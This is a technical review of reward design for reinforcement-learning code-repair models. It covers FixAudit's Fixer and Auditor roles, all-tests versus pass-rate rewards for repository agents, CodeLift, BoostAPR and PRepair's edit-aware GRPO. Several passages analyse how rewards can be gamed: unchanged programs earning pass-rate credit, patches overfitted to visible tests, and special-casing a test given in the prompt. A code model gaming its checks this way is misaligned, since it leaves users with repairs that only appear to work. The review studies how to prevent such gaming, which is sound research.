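After stage B, a repair may pass every public test and still be wrong. The Auditor takes the specification and the repaired program, generates a test input, and predicts the correct output. It receives no reward unless this prediction matches the reference solution's output. If it matches, the Auditor receives one reward for breaking the current repair and another for breaking other round-1 repairs of the same problem, each weighted 0.5. Tang and colleagues added the second reward because most valid tests break nothing, which would leave the Auditor with very little feedback.

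One FixAudit example shows the roles working together. The problem gives an integer X and a list of excluded integers, and asks for the nearest integer to X, positive or not, that is not on the list. If two are equally near, the answer is the smaller one. The first attempt began its search at distance 1 from X and so never considered X itself. The Fixer started the search at distance 0, which raised the hidden tests passed from 10 to 13 out of 15.

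The program still required every candidate `c` to satisfy `c > 0`. The Auditor proposed a test in which X is 1 and the list contains only 1. The integers 0 and 2 are equally near, so the answer is 0, but the program printed 2. The Fixer then changed the condition to `c >= 0`, and the program passed all 15 tests. The new condition still rules out negative answers, which is harmless if X and the excluded integers are always positive, because 0 is then available and nearer than any negative number. If the list could contain 0, the program would still have a bug.

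The Auditor is often wrong about the correct output. Tang and colleagues collected its tests on two benchmarks and checked those that had a reference solution.

| | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests checked | 1,039 | 541 |
| Wrong expected output | 254 (24.4%) | 158 (29.2%) |
| Right expected output, exposes a bug | 134 (12.9%) | 173 (32.0%) |
| Right expected output, program passes | 651 (62.7%) | 210 (38.8%) |

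On APPS, almost twice as many tests had a wrong answer as exposed a bug. A Fixer that had to pass every test would sometimes have to break a correct program. In stage D, Tang and colleagues therefore show the Fixer the Auditor's test as a hint, but the reward does not depend on whether the repair passes it.

### The round-2 reward

Stage D starts from a round-1 repair *P′* and rewards the Fixer according to the hidden tests that the next repair, *P″*, passes. Let Δ be the number of hidden tests that *P″* passes and *P′* failed. The reward is

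$$R^{(2)} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } P'' \text{ fails any test that } P' \text{ passed} \\ \min(1,\ 0.1\,\Delta) + B & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *B* is 1 if *P″* passes every hidden test and 0 if it does not. Each newly passed test is worth 0.1, up to a total of 1, and a complete repair earns a further 1.

For a problem with 15 hidden tests, some possible results are:

| Hidden tests passed before | What the second repair does | Hidden tests passed after | Reward |
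|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Fixes both failures | 15 | 1.2 |
| 13 | Fixes one failure, breaks nothing | 14 | 0.1 |
| 13 | Changes nothing | 13 | 0 |
| 3 | Fixes all 12 failures | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | Fixes 11 failures, breaks nothing | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | Fixes all 12 failures, breaks one passing test | 14 | 0 |
| 15 | Changes nothing, or rewrites without damage | 15 | 1 |

The first row is the nearest-integer example. The two repairs that raise the number of passing tests from 3 to 14 earn different rewards, one 1 and the other 0. GenProg's fitness function also gave credit for partial repairs, but a variant could make up for a broken test by fixing another. Under the round-2 reward, a repair that breaks a passing test earns 0 however many others it fixes.

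This strictness could be a problem when the first attempt uses the wrong algorithm. Such a program should be replaced, but it may pass a few tests by luck. A replacement that passes every test except one that used to pass earns nothing, while a small patch that makes one more test pass earns 0.1. A complete and correct replacement still earns the maximum of 2, so the reward discourages only imperfect rewrites.

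The reward counts only hidden tests, so a repair that passes only the Auditor's test, which is in the prompt, earns 0. This also removes the incentive to write a special case for that test.

The last row of the table shows the only case in which FixAudit rewards a no-change answer. If *P′* is already correct, returning it unchanged or rewriting it harmlessly earns 1, and breaking it earns 0. Training on such programs could teach the Fixer to disregard a false hint. Tang and colleagues write that the Fixer must judge whether a hint points to a real bug, but they do not say whether stage D included correct programs. They describe the Auditor as supplying a bug-revealing test for each round-1 repair, and a correct program has no valid test of that kind. If they filtered out correct programs, a no-change answer earned no reward in either round.

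### Training and results

Tang and colleagues started from the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. They took training problems from TACO, a collection of programming contest problems, keeping those with at least 20 tests and removing any that overlapped with the benchmarks, which left 6,981. For stage A, a larger model, QwQ-32B, produced 20,000 worked answers for each of the two tasks, and the researchers kept those with the right result: 17,243 for predicting a program's output and 14,946 for deriving the correct output from the specification. Each of the three reinforcement learning stages ran for 100 steps.

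The evaluation used four sets of contest problems: 300 from APPS, 165 from CodeContests, 300 from xCodeEval, and LiveCodeBench. Each multi-step method could call the model up to 20 times per problem. One FixAudit cycle takes four calls: the base model writes an attempt, the Fixer repairs it, the Auditor writes tests, and the Fixer repairs it again. After up to five cycles, FixAudit discards programs that fail a public test and submits the remaining program that passes the most Auditor tests.

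Averaged over the four benchmarks, FixAudit solved 34.66% of problems and passed 60.28% of hidden tests. It solved 40% to 50% more problems than the strongest competing systems built on the same model. A version of the paper that covers only the first three benchmarks reports a lower average and gives a detailed breakdown. That version compares FixAudit with CURE; Self-Repair, which shows an untrained model the failed test and asks for a fix; and Specine, which rewrites the problem statement and generates a new program.

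| Method | APPS | CodeContests | xCodeEval | Average solved | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, no repair | 19.67% | 5.45% | 10.67% | 11.93% | 27.64% |
| Self-Repair (7B) | 21.67% | 6.06% | 12.00% | 13.24% | 25.47% |
| Specine (7B) | 37.70% | 10.30% | 18.70% | 22.23% | 45.60% |
| CURE (7B) | 37.30% | 11.90% | 18.30% | 22.50% | 53.03% |
| FixAudit (7B) | 49.70% | 19.80% | 21.70% | 30.40% | 56.77% |
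| 32B model, no repair | 35.70% | 11.00% | 26.30% | 24.33% | 40.40% |

Self-Repair solved slightly more problems than the unaided model but passed a smaller share of the tests. Asking an untrained model for repairs may therefore fix some programs while damaging others, although these averages cannot show how often that happened. FixAudit improved on both measures.

FixAudit did best on APPS and CodeContests. On xCodeEval, the 32-billion-parameter model solved more problems in a single attempt than FixAudit did with 20 calls, and CURE passed a slightly larger share of the tests. Most of FixAudit's gain came in the first cycle, after which it had solved an average of 26.48% of problems, more than Specine or CURE did with their full budgets. Four more cycles added about four percentage points.

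### No ablation removes the gate

Tang and colleagues ran six ablations, experiments that each remove or change one part of a system to measure what it contributes. All six lowered the average solve rate on the three benchmarks.

| Version | APPS | CodeContests | xCodeEval | Average solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FixAudit | 49.70% | 19.80% | 21.70% | 30.40% | |
| Without stage A | 40.30% | 12.10% | 18.70% | 23.70% | −6.70 |
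| Stage B only, without Auditor or second Fixer stage | 38.00% | 8.00% | 17.00% | 21.00% | −9.40 |
| Without Auditor tests in the final selection | 46.30% | 16.90% | 22.60% | 28.60% | −1.80 |
| Auditor cannot see the program | 45.30% | 15.20% | 19.50% | 26.67% | −3.73 |
| Auditor earns nothing for breaking other repairs | 49.20% | 19.60% | 20.50% | 29.77% | −0.63 |
| Second Fixer stage must pass the Auditor's test | 47.20% | 17.30% | 19.65% | 28.05% | −2.35 |

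Stopping training after stage B caused the largest drop. Tang and colleagues let this version repeat its repairs until it had produced as many programs as the full system, and they attribute the gap to the Auditor loop. But the full system also had two more stages of training, one of which used a different reward for the Fixer. Some of the 9.4-point gap may come from rewarding progress on hidden tests, or from the extra training.

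The paper describes the final selection as counting "valid" Auditor tests, and elsewhere defines a valid test as one that agrees with the reference solution, which a user with a new problem would not have. This leaves some uncertainty about the results, but removing the Auditor's tests from the selection had a modest effect. FixAudit still solved 28.60% of problems without them, well ahead of CURE.

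Only the last ablation changes what the Fixer is rewarded for. It supports treating the Auditor's tests as hints, because performance fell by 2.35 points when the Fixer was required to pass them. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to tests with wrong expected outputs.

None of the six removes the gate. Tang and colleagues write that the gate trains the Fixer to keep correct code and change only the faulty logic, but their experiments do not test this claim. They do not report how much code the Fixer changes or how often its repairs break passing tests, before or after training. The higher solve rates do not show whether the claim is true, since a model can solve more problems by getting better at finding bugs while causing as much damage as before. Some damage is also missing from the final results, because FixAudit can submit the earlier version when the second repair breaks a program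 that the first had fixed.

A direct test would train two Fixers that differed only in the gate, then compare their edit sizes and broken tests before any selection. The paper's only evidence that the Fixer makes small edits is the nearest-integer program, where the last repair added a single character, and Tang and colleagues chose that program as an illustration.

*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing measurements for a related reward. The study trained models on programs with one-line bugs using an all-tests reward, which also gives zero for every regression, and then asked them to debug programs that were already correct. Training reduced the share of these programs that a nine-billion-parameter model broke from 18.7% to 11.4%. However, the share it left untouched also fell, from 36.6% to 30.7%, and its edits to the faulty programs still averaged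 11.9 lines. Damage can therefore fall under a reward that gives nothing for regressions, even if edits remain large and the model leaves correct code alone less often. It is uncertain whether the reward caused the fall in damage, because the study did not train a comparison model with a reward that tolerated regressions.

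## Training coding agents on whole repositories: all tests or partial credit

Most tests in a software repository already pass, so a do-no-harm gate protects far more than it did in FixAudit. Models that repair repositories usually work as agents, which search files, edit code and run commands over many steps before submitting a patch. Their training commonly uses an all-tests reward, which includes such a gate.

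In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a patch a score of 1 if it passes every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test, and 0 otherwise. A patch that breaks a pass-to-pass test therefore scores 0 even if it passes every fail-to-pass test. They also penalise long responses and failed tool calls, but their reward does not depend directly on how much code the patch changes. *SWE-World* (2026) describes the same rule for training without running tests, where a language model predicts the test results and is instructed to return 0 if any test of either kind fails.

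A Django bug in *FC-SWE* (2026) shows how an all-tests reward can catch regressions that the target test misses. The code set a flag only inside a loop, so the flag had no value if the loop never ran. One agent moved the flag assignment to just before the loop. Another added an assignment before the loop and kept the original, which resets the flag on each iteration. Both patches pass the one target test, but the first causes 30 regressions and the second causes none, so only the second earns the reward.

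The gate protects only the tests on its lists. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that in SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE, two collections of training tasks, tests outside the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists do not affect the reward.

### When every attempt earns zero

Under an all-tests reward, hard issues produce no successes for a model to learn from. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,455 repository issues, with eight attempts at each. Under the all-tests reward, rewards differed within only 47.9% of the groups of attempts, and the model learned nothing from the other groups.

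An all-tests reward gives zero to some patches that are nearly right. *Zero2Repo* (2026) asks agents to build whole repositories from a specification. Of 121 submissions that fell short of a full pass, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. On one task, a submission can pass 387 of 388 tests and would still earn zero under an all-tests reward.

In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team at the technology company Kuaishou keeps the all-tests rule and adds credit for failed attempts. Its reward has three parts:

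- The core task score follows the all-tests rule and has the highest weight.
- Behaviour penalties apply to every attempt, for faults such as malformed tool calls and temporary files left in the repository.
- Failed attempts can earn credit for finding the relevant files and for the tests they pass.

The team argues that giving every failed attempt a reward of zero gives the agent little feedback on the steps it got right. In many failed attempts, the agent finds the right code but then misses one decisive step, such as reading the assertion in the test.

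The report describes the partial credit for tests in two ways. In its main text, an attempt earns credit for passing any subset of the tests, which would include tests that the unmodified program already passes. Its summary of the reward rules limits the credit to attempts that make measurable progress "without introducing regressions", which would add a second do-no-harm condition. The finished model solved 65.2% of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of harder repository tasks, but how much the partial credit contributed is unknown because the team publishes neither the weights nor an experiment without this credit.

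A strict reward also needs reliable test runs, because one false failure cancels the reward for a correct repair. The KwaiKAT team found that about 16% of early attempts contained at least one failure caused by the test environment rather than the agent. Fixing the environment brought the error rate below 2%, and training collapsed far less often.

### How a pass rate rewards doing nothing

The simplest form of partial credit is the pass rate over all tests. In a repository, most of this credit comes from tests that passed before the agent made any changes. Suppose an issue has two target tests and 98 tests that already pass. An agent that submits the program unchanged has a pass rate of 98%. An agent that makes both target tests pass but breaks three others has a pass rate of 97%, so it gets a lower reward than the agent that changed nothing.

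The pass rate gives a broken test the same weight as a fixed one. When two tests fail and 98 pass, a perfect repair raises the rate by only 0.02, while a careless edit to a widely used function can lower it by many times that.

Xu and colleagues trained an agent on the raw pass rate, and its performance collapsed. Under their stopping rule, a run counted as collapsed if its score on a set of test issues stayed below the untrained model's for 30 steps in a row. To find the cause, they computed the rewards that one set of patches would receive under the pass rate. The average loss for patches that did net damage was 3.71 times the average gain for patches that made net progress. In the collapsing run, 58.3% of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

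Xu and colleagues conclude that the pass rate made the agent too conservative. Here, being conservative means leaving code alone without judging when to do so. The evidence is indirect, because a patch can change code without changing any test result, and they do not report how often the agent submitted no edit.

### Scoring the two kinds of test separately

A designer can avoid this imbalance by computing one pass rate for the target tests and another for the previously passing tests. Xu and colleagues tested the harmonic mean of the two rates. If *f* is the share of target tests that pass and *p* is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, the reward is

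$$R = \frac{2fp}{f+p}$$

and it is 0 when both rates are 0. An unmodified program has *f* = 0, so it earns nothing.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to write machine-checked proofs and, in one version of the task, a repository patch as well. The patch's score is the share of target tests it newly makes pass minus the share of protected tests it breaks, plus a bonus for resolving the issue completely. The agents' success rate on new issues rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, but training also rewarded the proofs, so the patch score may not explain the whole gain.

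The table applies these rules to the issue with 100 tests.

| Submitted patch | Targets fixed | Passing tests kept | All-tests reward | Pass rate | Harmonic mean | Gains minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 of 2 | 98 of 98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes nothing, breaks three | 0 of 2 | 95 of 98 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Fixes one, breaks nothing | 1 of 2 | 98 of 98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
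| Fixes both, breaks three | 2 of 2 | 95 of 98 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Fixes both, breaks half | 2 of 2 | 49 of 98 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Fixes both, breaks nothing | 2 of 2 | 98 of 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 plus bonus |

Both separate scores no longer reward inaction, but they penalise regressions only lightly. Each target accounts for half of its rate, while each protected test accounts for about one hundredth of its rate. A patch that fixes both targets and breaks 49 protected tests therefore gets the same score as one that fixes a single target and breaks none. A do-no-harm gate would reduce the first patch's score to 0 and leave the second's unchanged.

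*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) combines three reward terms: one for passing every test, one for the share of target tests fixed, and one for the share of previously passing tests kept. An unmodified program earns the full third term. CROCODIL, a repair system that also rewards small edits, likewise weights target tests and previously passing tests separately.

How much the third term matters depends on how training compares the attempts. Xiao and colleagues standardise each term within the group before adding them, so the weights largely cancel out and a small difference in one term can count as much as a large difference in another. Suppose four attempts at the issue consist of two unmodified programs, one patch that fixes both targets and breaks three tests, and one that only breaks three. Their advantages, before a final rescaling in Xiao and colleagues' method, would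 be:

| Attempt | All-tests reward | Pass rate | Harmonic mean | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (two attempts) | 0 | +0.82 | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| Fixes both, breaks three | 0 | 0 | +1.73 | +0.73 |
| Fixes nothing, breaks three | 0 | −1.63 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The all-tests reward provides no training signal here. The pass rate makes doing nothing more likely and does not reinforce the real fix. The harmonic mean strongly reinforces the fix, along with the three regressions it causes. Xiao and colleagues' method reinforces the fix most, but it also reinforces the unmodified programs. If none of the four attempts had fixed a target, only the third term would differ between them, and training would reinforce leaving the code alone.

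### BoostAPR and its penalty on patch size

BoostAPR combines an overall pass rate with an edit penalty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, first trained a 32-billion-parameter code model on repairs written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only those that passed every test. They then sampled four patches for each training bug, ran the tests, and gave each patch the score

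$$r^* = w_{\text{apply}}\,r_{\text{apply}} + w_{\text{test}}\,r_{\text{test}} - \gamma\,\min(\eta\,|\Delta|,\ r_{\max})$$

Here *r*_apply is 1 if the patch can be applied to the code, *r*_test is the pass rate over all tests, and |Δ| is the size of the edit. The penalty grows with the size of the edit until it reaches a cap. The cap keeps the penalty from ruling out large repairs for bugs that need them, but a patch already over the limit can grow further without increasing the penalty.

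Li and colleagues do not publish the weights or the cap, but invented values show how even a mild edit penalty can outweigh the reward for a fix that barely raises the pass rate. Suppose the pass rate has a weight of 1 and each changed line subtracts 0.002, up to a total of 0.1. On the issue with 100 tests, a perfect 12-line repair would gain 0.02 from the tests and lose 0.024 for its size, scoring slightly below a patch that only added a one-line comment. Because of the cap, patches of 60 and 600 lines would both lose 0.1.

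Li and colleagues use the scored patches to train two smaller reward models. These models, rather than the score itself, supply the reward when the repair model is trained with reinforcement learning.

The sequence-level model predicts the quality of a whole patch from its text, without seeing the issue or the rest of the code. It ranked 82.4% of pairs of held-out patches correctly. Giving it the full context lowered the final repair rate from 40.7% to 38.9%. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the model learned to recognise easy issues instead of good patches. The model runs no tests, so it can penalise a regression only if something in the patch suggests one.

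The line-level model divides that score among the edited parts of the patch. It learns from the error traces of failed tests, treating edits on the path to a failure as harmful. This could focus the penalty on the edit that caused a regression. But when a patch passes every test, all its edits count as helpful, so the model gets no direct evidence that some were unnecessary.

A separate format rule subtracts 1.5 from the reward for any answer that is not a patch. This discourages empty answers, but it would not stop an agent from submitting a patch that only adds a harmless comment.

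Li and colleagues trained on Python repositories and evaluated on Defects4J, SWE-bench Verified (500 checked issues from SWE-bench), HumanEval-Java (164 small functions with inserted bugs) and QuixBugs (40 classic algorithmic bugs). The table gives the share of bugs solved with one patch each.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J | HumanEval-Java | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.8% | 11.3% | 64.0% | 90.0% |
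| After training on example repairs | 23.4% | 14.9% | 73.1% | 92.5% |
| With the sequence-level reward | 38.3% | 19.2% | 79.4% | 95.0% |
| With both reward models | 40.7% | 24.8% | 84.5% | 95.0% |

Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from reinforcement learning with the sequence-level model. The line-level model helped more on Java, which was absent from the training data. Rewarding similarity to the developers' patch instead of test results gave 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.3% for the sequence-level reward.

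BoostAPR's ablations vary the reward models' inputs, their training and how they divide credit among edits. None removes the size penalty, and the paper does not report average patch sizes or regression rates. It therefore provides no evidence on whether the penalty made edits smaller or prevented any fixes.

BoostAPR improved with a pass rate in its reward, whereas Xu and colleagues' agent collapsed. Several differences between the systems could explain this. BoostAPR started from successful example repairs, penalised drift from its earlier behaviour, and used a learned prediction of the score instead of the score itself. Neither paper tests which of these differences mattered.

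### Strict and partial rewards compared

The argument for rewarding an agent only when all tests pass is that it cannot earn the reward by doing nothing or by passing only the easy tests. Others favour partial credit because it distinguishes between failures, which an agent needs in order to learn when none of its attempts succeed. Controlled comparisons support both arguments, but they also show that more variation in reward is not enough by itself.

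*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on programs written from scratch. The problem of the 98% pass rate does not arise here, because there is no existing program to leave unchanged. In the main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning but did not improve the final results. A seven-billion-parameter model solved 40.9% of problems in one try after training with partial credit and 40.6% after training with the all-tests reward. With 16 tries, the figures were 55.6% and 57.6%. A second model solved 44.2% of problems in one try with partial credit and 46.4% with the all-tests reward.

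They traced the result to failed programs that pass many tests for the wrong reasons. In one problem, the program must compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a promising method but passed none because of a logical error. Rewarding the pass rate reinforces the first program and discourages the second, although the second is closer to a correct solution.

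Li, Liu and colleagues studied 392 problems on which no sampled program passed every test, and used a language model to judge which programs a small correction could fix. In 225 of these problems, rewarding programs by pass rate gave a positive advantage to a program with a poor approach and a negative advantage to one that was nearly right.

Separate scoring did little better in repositories. Xu and colleagues trained the same model with different rewards and measured the share of issues it solved in one attempt.

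| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python issues |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.00% | 12.17% |
| All-tests | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| CodeLift | 38.30% | 20.16% |

The harmonic mean avoided the collapse but roughly tied with the all-tests reward. CodeLift, Xu and colleagues' own method, did better on both benchmarks. It groups tests that give identical results across the eight attempts and counts each group once. It gives more weight to groups of tests that fewer kinds of patch pass, and none to tests that every patch passes. A protected test therefore counts only when at least one attempt breaks it. With CodeLift, 75.1% of the sets of eight attempts contained a usable difference in reward. Xu and colleagues trained only once with each reward, so their results do not show how much repeated runs would vary.

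CodeLift has no do-no-harm gate. In the example of four attempts, if both harmful patches break the same three tests, the targets and the broken tests each form a group with a weight of 0.5. The unmodified program then scores 0.5 because it still passes those three tests, and the patch that fixes both targets but breaks the three tests also scores 0.5. CodeLift penalises the regressions far more than the harmonic mean does, but it still gives credit for leaving the program unchanged when other attempts break tests.

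CodeLift also scores the code during an attempt, when the agent runs tests. In one case, an agent had to make NumPy, a numerical library, accept version numbers such as 10.0.1. Its first edit passed all eight tests, but the agent then rewrote the whole pattern for matching version numbers and broke five of them. A reward based only on the final patch would discourage both edits. CodeLift gave the first edit an advantage of +0.14 and the second −0.52, so training reinforced the working repair and penalised the unnecessary rewrite.

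Late in training, agents trained with CodeLift had fewer and smaller drops in the pass rate during an attempt than those trained with the all-tests reward. A partial reward can therefore reduce damage without a strict gate, at least during training. Xu and colleagues do not report how much code either group changed.

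## PRepair: edits grow when only correctness is rewarded

Ke and colleagues measured how much code a model changed during training under two rewards that differ only in whether edit size counts. Their method, PRepair, creates buggy programs from correct ones and trains a model to repair them, with a penalty on edit size. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same bugs using ordinary GRPO and a reward that required all tests to pass. A repair that broke a previously passing test therefore earned zero, as it would under a do-no-harm gate, but the edits still grew. The edit cost, which is the number of changed lines divided by the length of the buggy program, rose above 0.6 during training.

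### Counting repairs that are both correct and small

Edit cost alone would favour a model that never edits anything. Ke and colleagues therefore combine it with correctness in a measure called fix_p@k. A repair counts if it passes every test and its edit cost is at most *p* times that of the reference fix. As in pass@k, the score is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers counts, which they estimate from 20 answers per bug.

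The reference fix for the leap-year function changes one line of four, an edit cost of 0.25. A repair may change one line under fix_1 and two under fix_2. The rewrite that counts divisors is correct but fails both, because its edit cost is 0.75. The overfitted `% 200` patch would pass fix_1, because it changes one line and passes all five tests.

Ke and colleagues remove comments and formatting before comparing programs, so changes to these don't count as edits. They count changed lines rather than tokens because reviewers read changes line by line and replacing one token can change everything a line does. When they repeated the Verilog evaluation counting tokens, the trained and untrained versions of their model ranked in the same order.

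### How PRepair makes its bugs

In the first stage, Self-Breaking, the model receives a correct program and its problem description and is told to insert subtle bugs while keeping the syntax valid and the structure intact. It writes 32 buggy versions of each program. Ke and colleagues keep four different versions and discard any that still pass all the tests. In the second stage, Self-Repairing, the model receives the problem description and a buggy program and is told to write a working version. The prompt does not ask for a small edit.

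They did this in two languages. The Python programs came from *LeetCodeDataset* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,869 programming exercises with an average of more than 100 test inputs each. A language model wrote the inputs, and a verified reference solution supplied the expected outputs. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong programs may still pass the tests. Self-Breaking produced 10,242 buggy programs from these exercises.

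The other language was Verilog, which engineers use to describe digital circuits. The Verilog training set contained 11,200 buggy programs. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a checker that simulates a generated circuit alongside a reference design. For a circuit without memory, it runs 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs and fails the circuit if any output differs from the reference. Circuits with a clock get a similar number of checks and, in most cases, a second round with random resets. This checker is much less likely to miss a regression than a handful of hand-written tests.

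Ke and colleagues evaluated Python repair on HumanEvalFix, a benchmark from *OctoPack* (2023) of 164 functions with bugs inserted by people. They built their own Verilog benchmark of 352 bugs, 137 of which give a signal the wrong width.

### The edit penalty in EA-GRPO

Ke and colleagues call their version of GRPO edit-aware, or EA-GRPO. It first checks how many repairs in the group are correct. Let *u*ᵢ be 1 if repair *i* passes every test and 0 otherwise, and let *G* be the size of the group. The penalty is active only if the share of correct repairs reaches a threshold α:

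$$T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{G}\sum_i u_i \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold is meant to let the model learn to fix a bug before it has to do so with small edits. The main setting is α = 0.8 with eight repairs per group, so at least seven must be correct.

The next step compares each correct repair with the other correct ones. If *D*ᵢ is its edit cost, and μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the edit costs of the correct repairs, its penalty is

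$$P_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{D_i-\mu}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ, called a sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A repair of average size gets a penalty of 0.5, a smaller one gets less and a larger one gets more. The final reward is

$$R_i = u_i\,(1-\beta\,T\,P_i)$$

with β = 0.05 in the main setting. A correct repair therefore always earns more than 0.95 and a failed one earns 0. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages in the usual way. The penalty does not need a reference fix, because it judges each edit against the model's other correct answers.

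Suppose the model makes eight attempts to repair a 20-line program. Four correct repairs change one line each, two change four lines each, one changes nine, and the eighth attempt fails. Seven of the eight are correct, so the penalty applies. The correct repairs change three lines on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the penalty is 0.33 for a one-line repair, 0.59 for a four-line repair and 0.90 for the nine-line repair. The table also shows the case where the eighth attempt is instead a correct one-line repair.

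| Repair | Reward, seven correct | Advantage, seven correct | Reward, all correct | Advantage, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one line | 0.984 | +0.40 | 0.983 | +0.70 |
| Changes four lines | 0.971 | +0.36 | 0.969 | −0.67 |
| Changes nine lines | 0.955 | +0.31 | 0.954 | −2.16 |
| Fails a test | 0 | −2.64 | | |

When one repair in the group fails, training reinforces the nine-line repair almost as much as the one-line repairs. When every repair is correct, training strongly discourages the nine-line repair, although its reward has hardly changed. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when the repairs differ only in edit size, even a tiny penalty determines the whole advantage, and β cancels out.

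### Effects on correctness and edit size

Ke and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with three and seven billion parameters. GRPO and EA-GRPO used identical training settings apart from the reward. The results for the larger model, in percent, were:

| 7B model | Python fix_1@1 | Verilog fix_1@1 | Verilog fix_1.5@1 | Verilog fix_2@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.67 | 36.70 | 42.86 | 48.98 |
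| GRPO, all-tests reward | 47.44 | 8.49 | 12.93 | 23.85 |
| EA-GRPO | 81.62 | 68.11 | 68.11 | 68.59 |

The all-tests reward made the model better at fixing bugs. On Verilog, pass@1 was about 57% before training. After EA-GRPO training it must have been at least 68.59%, because fix_2 counts only correct repairs. GRPO's pass@1 was 0.29 points lower than EA-GRPO's, so GRPO raised the share of correct repairs by at least 11 points, while the share that were both correct and small fell by 28 points. Most of GRPO's correct repairs changed more than twice as many lines as the reference fix. Weak tests are an unlikely explanation for the growth in edits, because Verilog had the more demanding checker.

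On Python, pass@1 was 89.82% with GRPO and 91.19% with EA-GRPO. Just over half of GRPO's correct repairs were as small as the reference fix, compared with nine in ten of EA-GRPO's.

The smaller model also made much more precise repairs with EA-GRPO, but the effect on correctness was mixed. Its pass@1 was 4.74 points higher than with GRPO on Verilog and 1.47 points lower on Python. On Python, its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct, also fell below the untrained model's.

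Changing the prompt instead of the reward achieved less. It raised the untrained 7B model's fix_1@1 on Verilog from 36.70% to only 38.00%. GPT-4's fix_1@1 rose from 2.30% to 22.13%, but its pass@1 fell by 13.53 points.

Ke and colleagues also tested whether smaller edits make repairs faster to generate. Their decoding method uses passages of the buggy program as a draft of the answer, so the model only has to confirm the tokens it keeps. On Verilog, the untrained model accepted 50% of the draft tokens, the GRPO model 26% and the EA-GRPO model 60%. Compared with the untrained model, generation was 35% slower with the GRPO model and about 15% faster with the EA-GRPO model. On Python, the differences were about 5% in each direction.

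### The threshold barely matters at a low penalty

Ke and colleagues varied the threshold and the size of the penalty for the 7B model on Python. A threshold of 1.1 cannot be reached, so it turns the penalty off and leaves ordinary GRPO.

| α | β | pass@1 | pass@5 | fix_1@1 | fix_2@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 90.73 | 92.66 | 81.74 | 88.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 85.06 | 85.36 | 80.27 | 84.09 |
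| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.19 | 92.90 | 81.62 | 89.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.78 | 91.22 | 77.93 | 86.62 |
| 1.1 | none | 89.82 | 91.70 | 47.44 | 60.88 |

The PRepair paper says that a low threshold makes the model neglect correctness. But with β at 0.05, removing the threshold lowered pass@1 by 0.46 points, which is less than one function out of 164, and fix_1@1 rose slightly.

This may be because the penalty is at most 0.05, while a correct repair scores nearly 1 more than a failed one. In a group with some failures, applying the penalty therefore makes little difference. In a group with no failures, the penalty alone determines the advantages, and it applies at either threshold. Zhan and colleagues note the same effect in their own reward, which combines test results with a score for precise edits. When every answer passes, the weight on the edit score makes no difference.

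Larger penalties lower correctness. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 at the usual threshold lowered pass@1 by 2.41 points and, because fewer repairs were correct, also lowered fix_1@1. In the example group with one failure, that change would cut the advantage of the nine-line repair from +0.31 to +0.02, so training would barely reinforce a correct answer. The threshold may matter more when the penalty is this strong. The run with α = 0.5 had a pass@1 3.72 points lower than the run with α = 0.8 and β = 0.25, even though its β was slightly smaller. Its pass@5 was almost the same as its pass@1, so extra attempts rarely fixed a bug that the first had missed.

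### A rounding function rewritten from scratch

One HumanEvalFix function takes a number written as text and returns the nearest integer, rounding halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The buggy version rounds halves the wrong way in both directions. The EA-GRPO model corrected it by swapping the "round up" and "round down" calls on two lines. The GRPO model replaced the whole function with one like this, shortened here and with clearer names:

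```python
def nearest(text):
    x = float(text)
    if x - floor(x) == 0.5:
        return ceil(x)
    if ceil(x) - x == 0.5:
        return floor(x)
    return round(x)
```

This gives the right answer for 14.5 but returns −14 for −14.5. The second condition was presumably meant for negative numbers, but any number halfway between two integers already meets the first, so the program never reaches the second.

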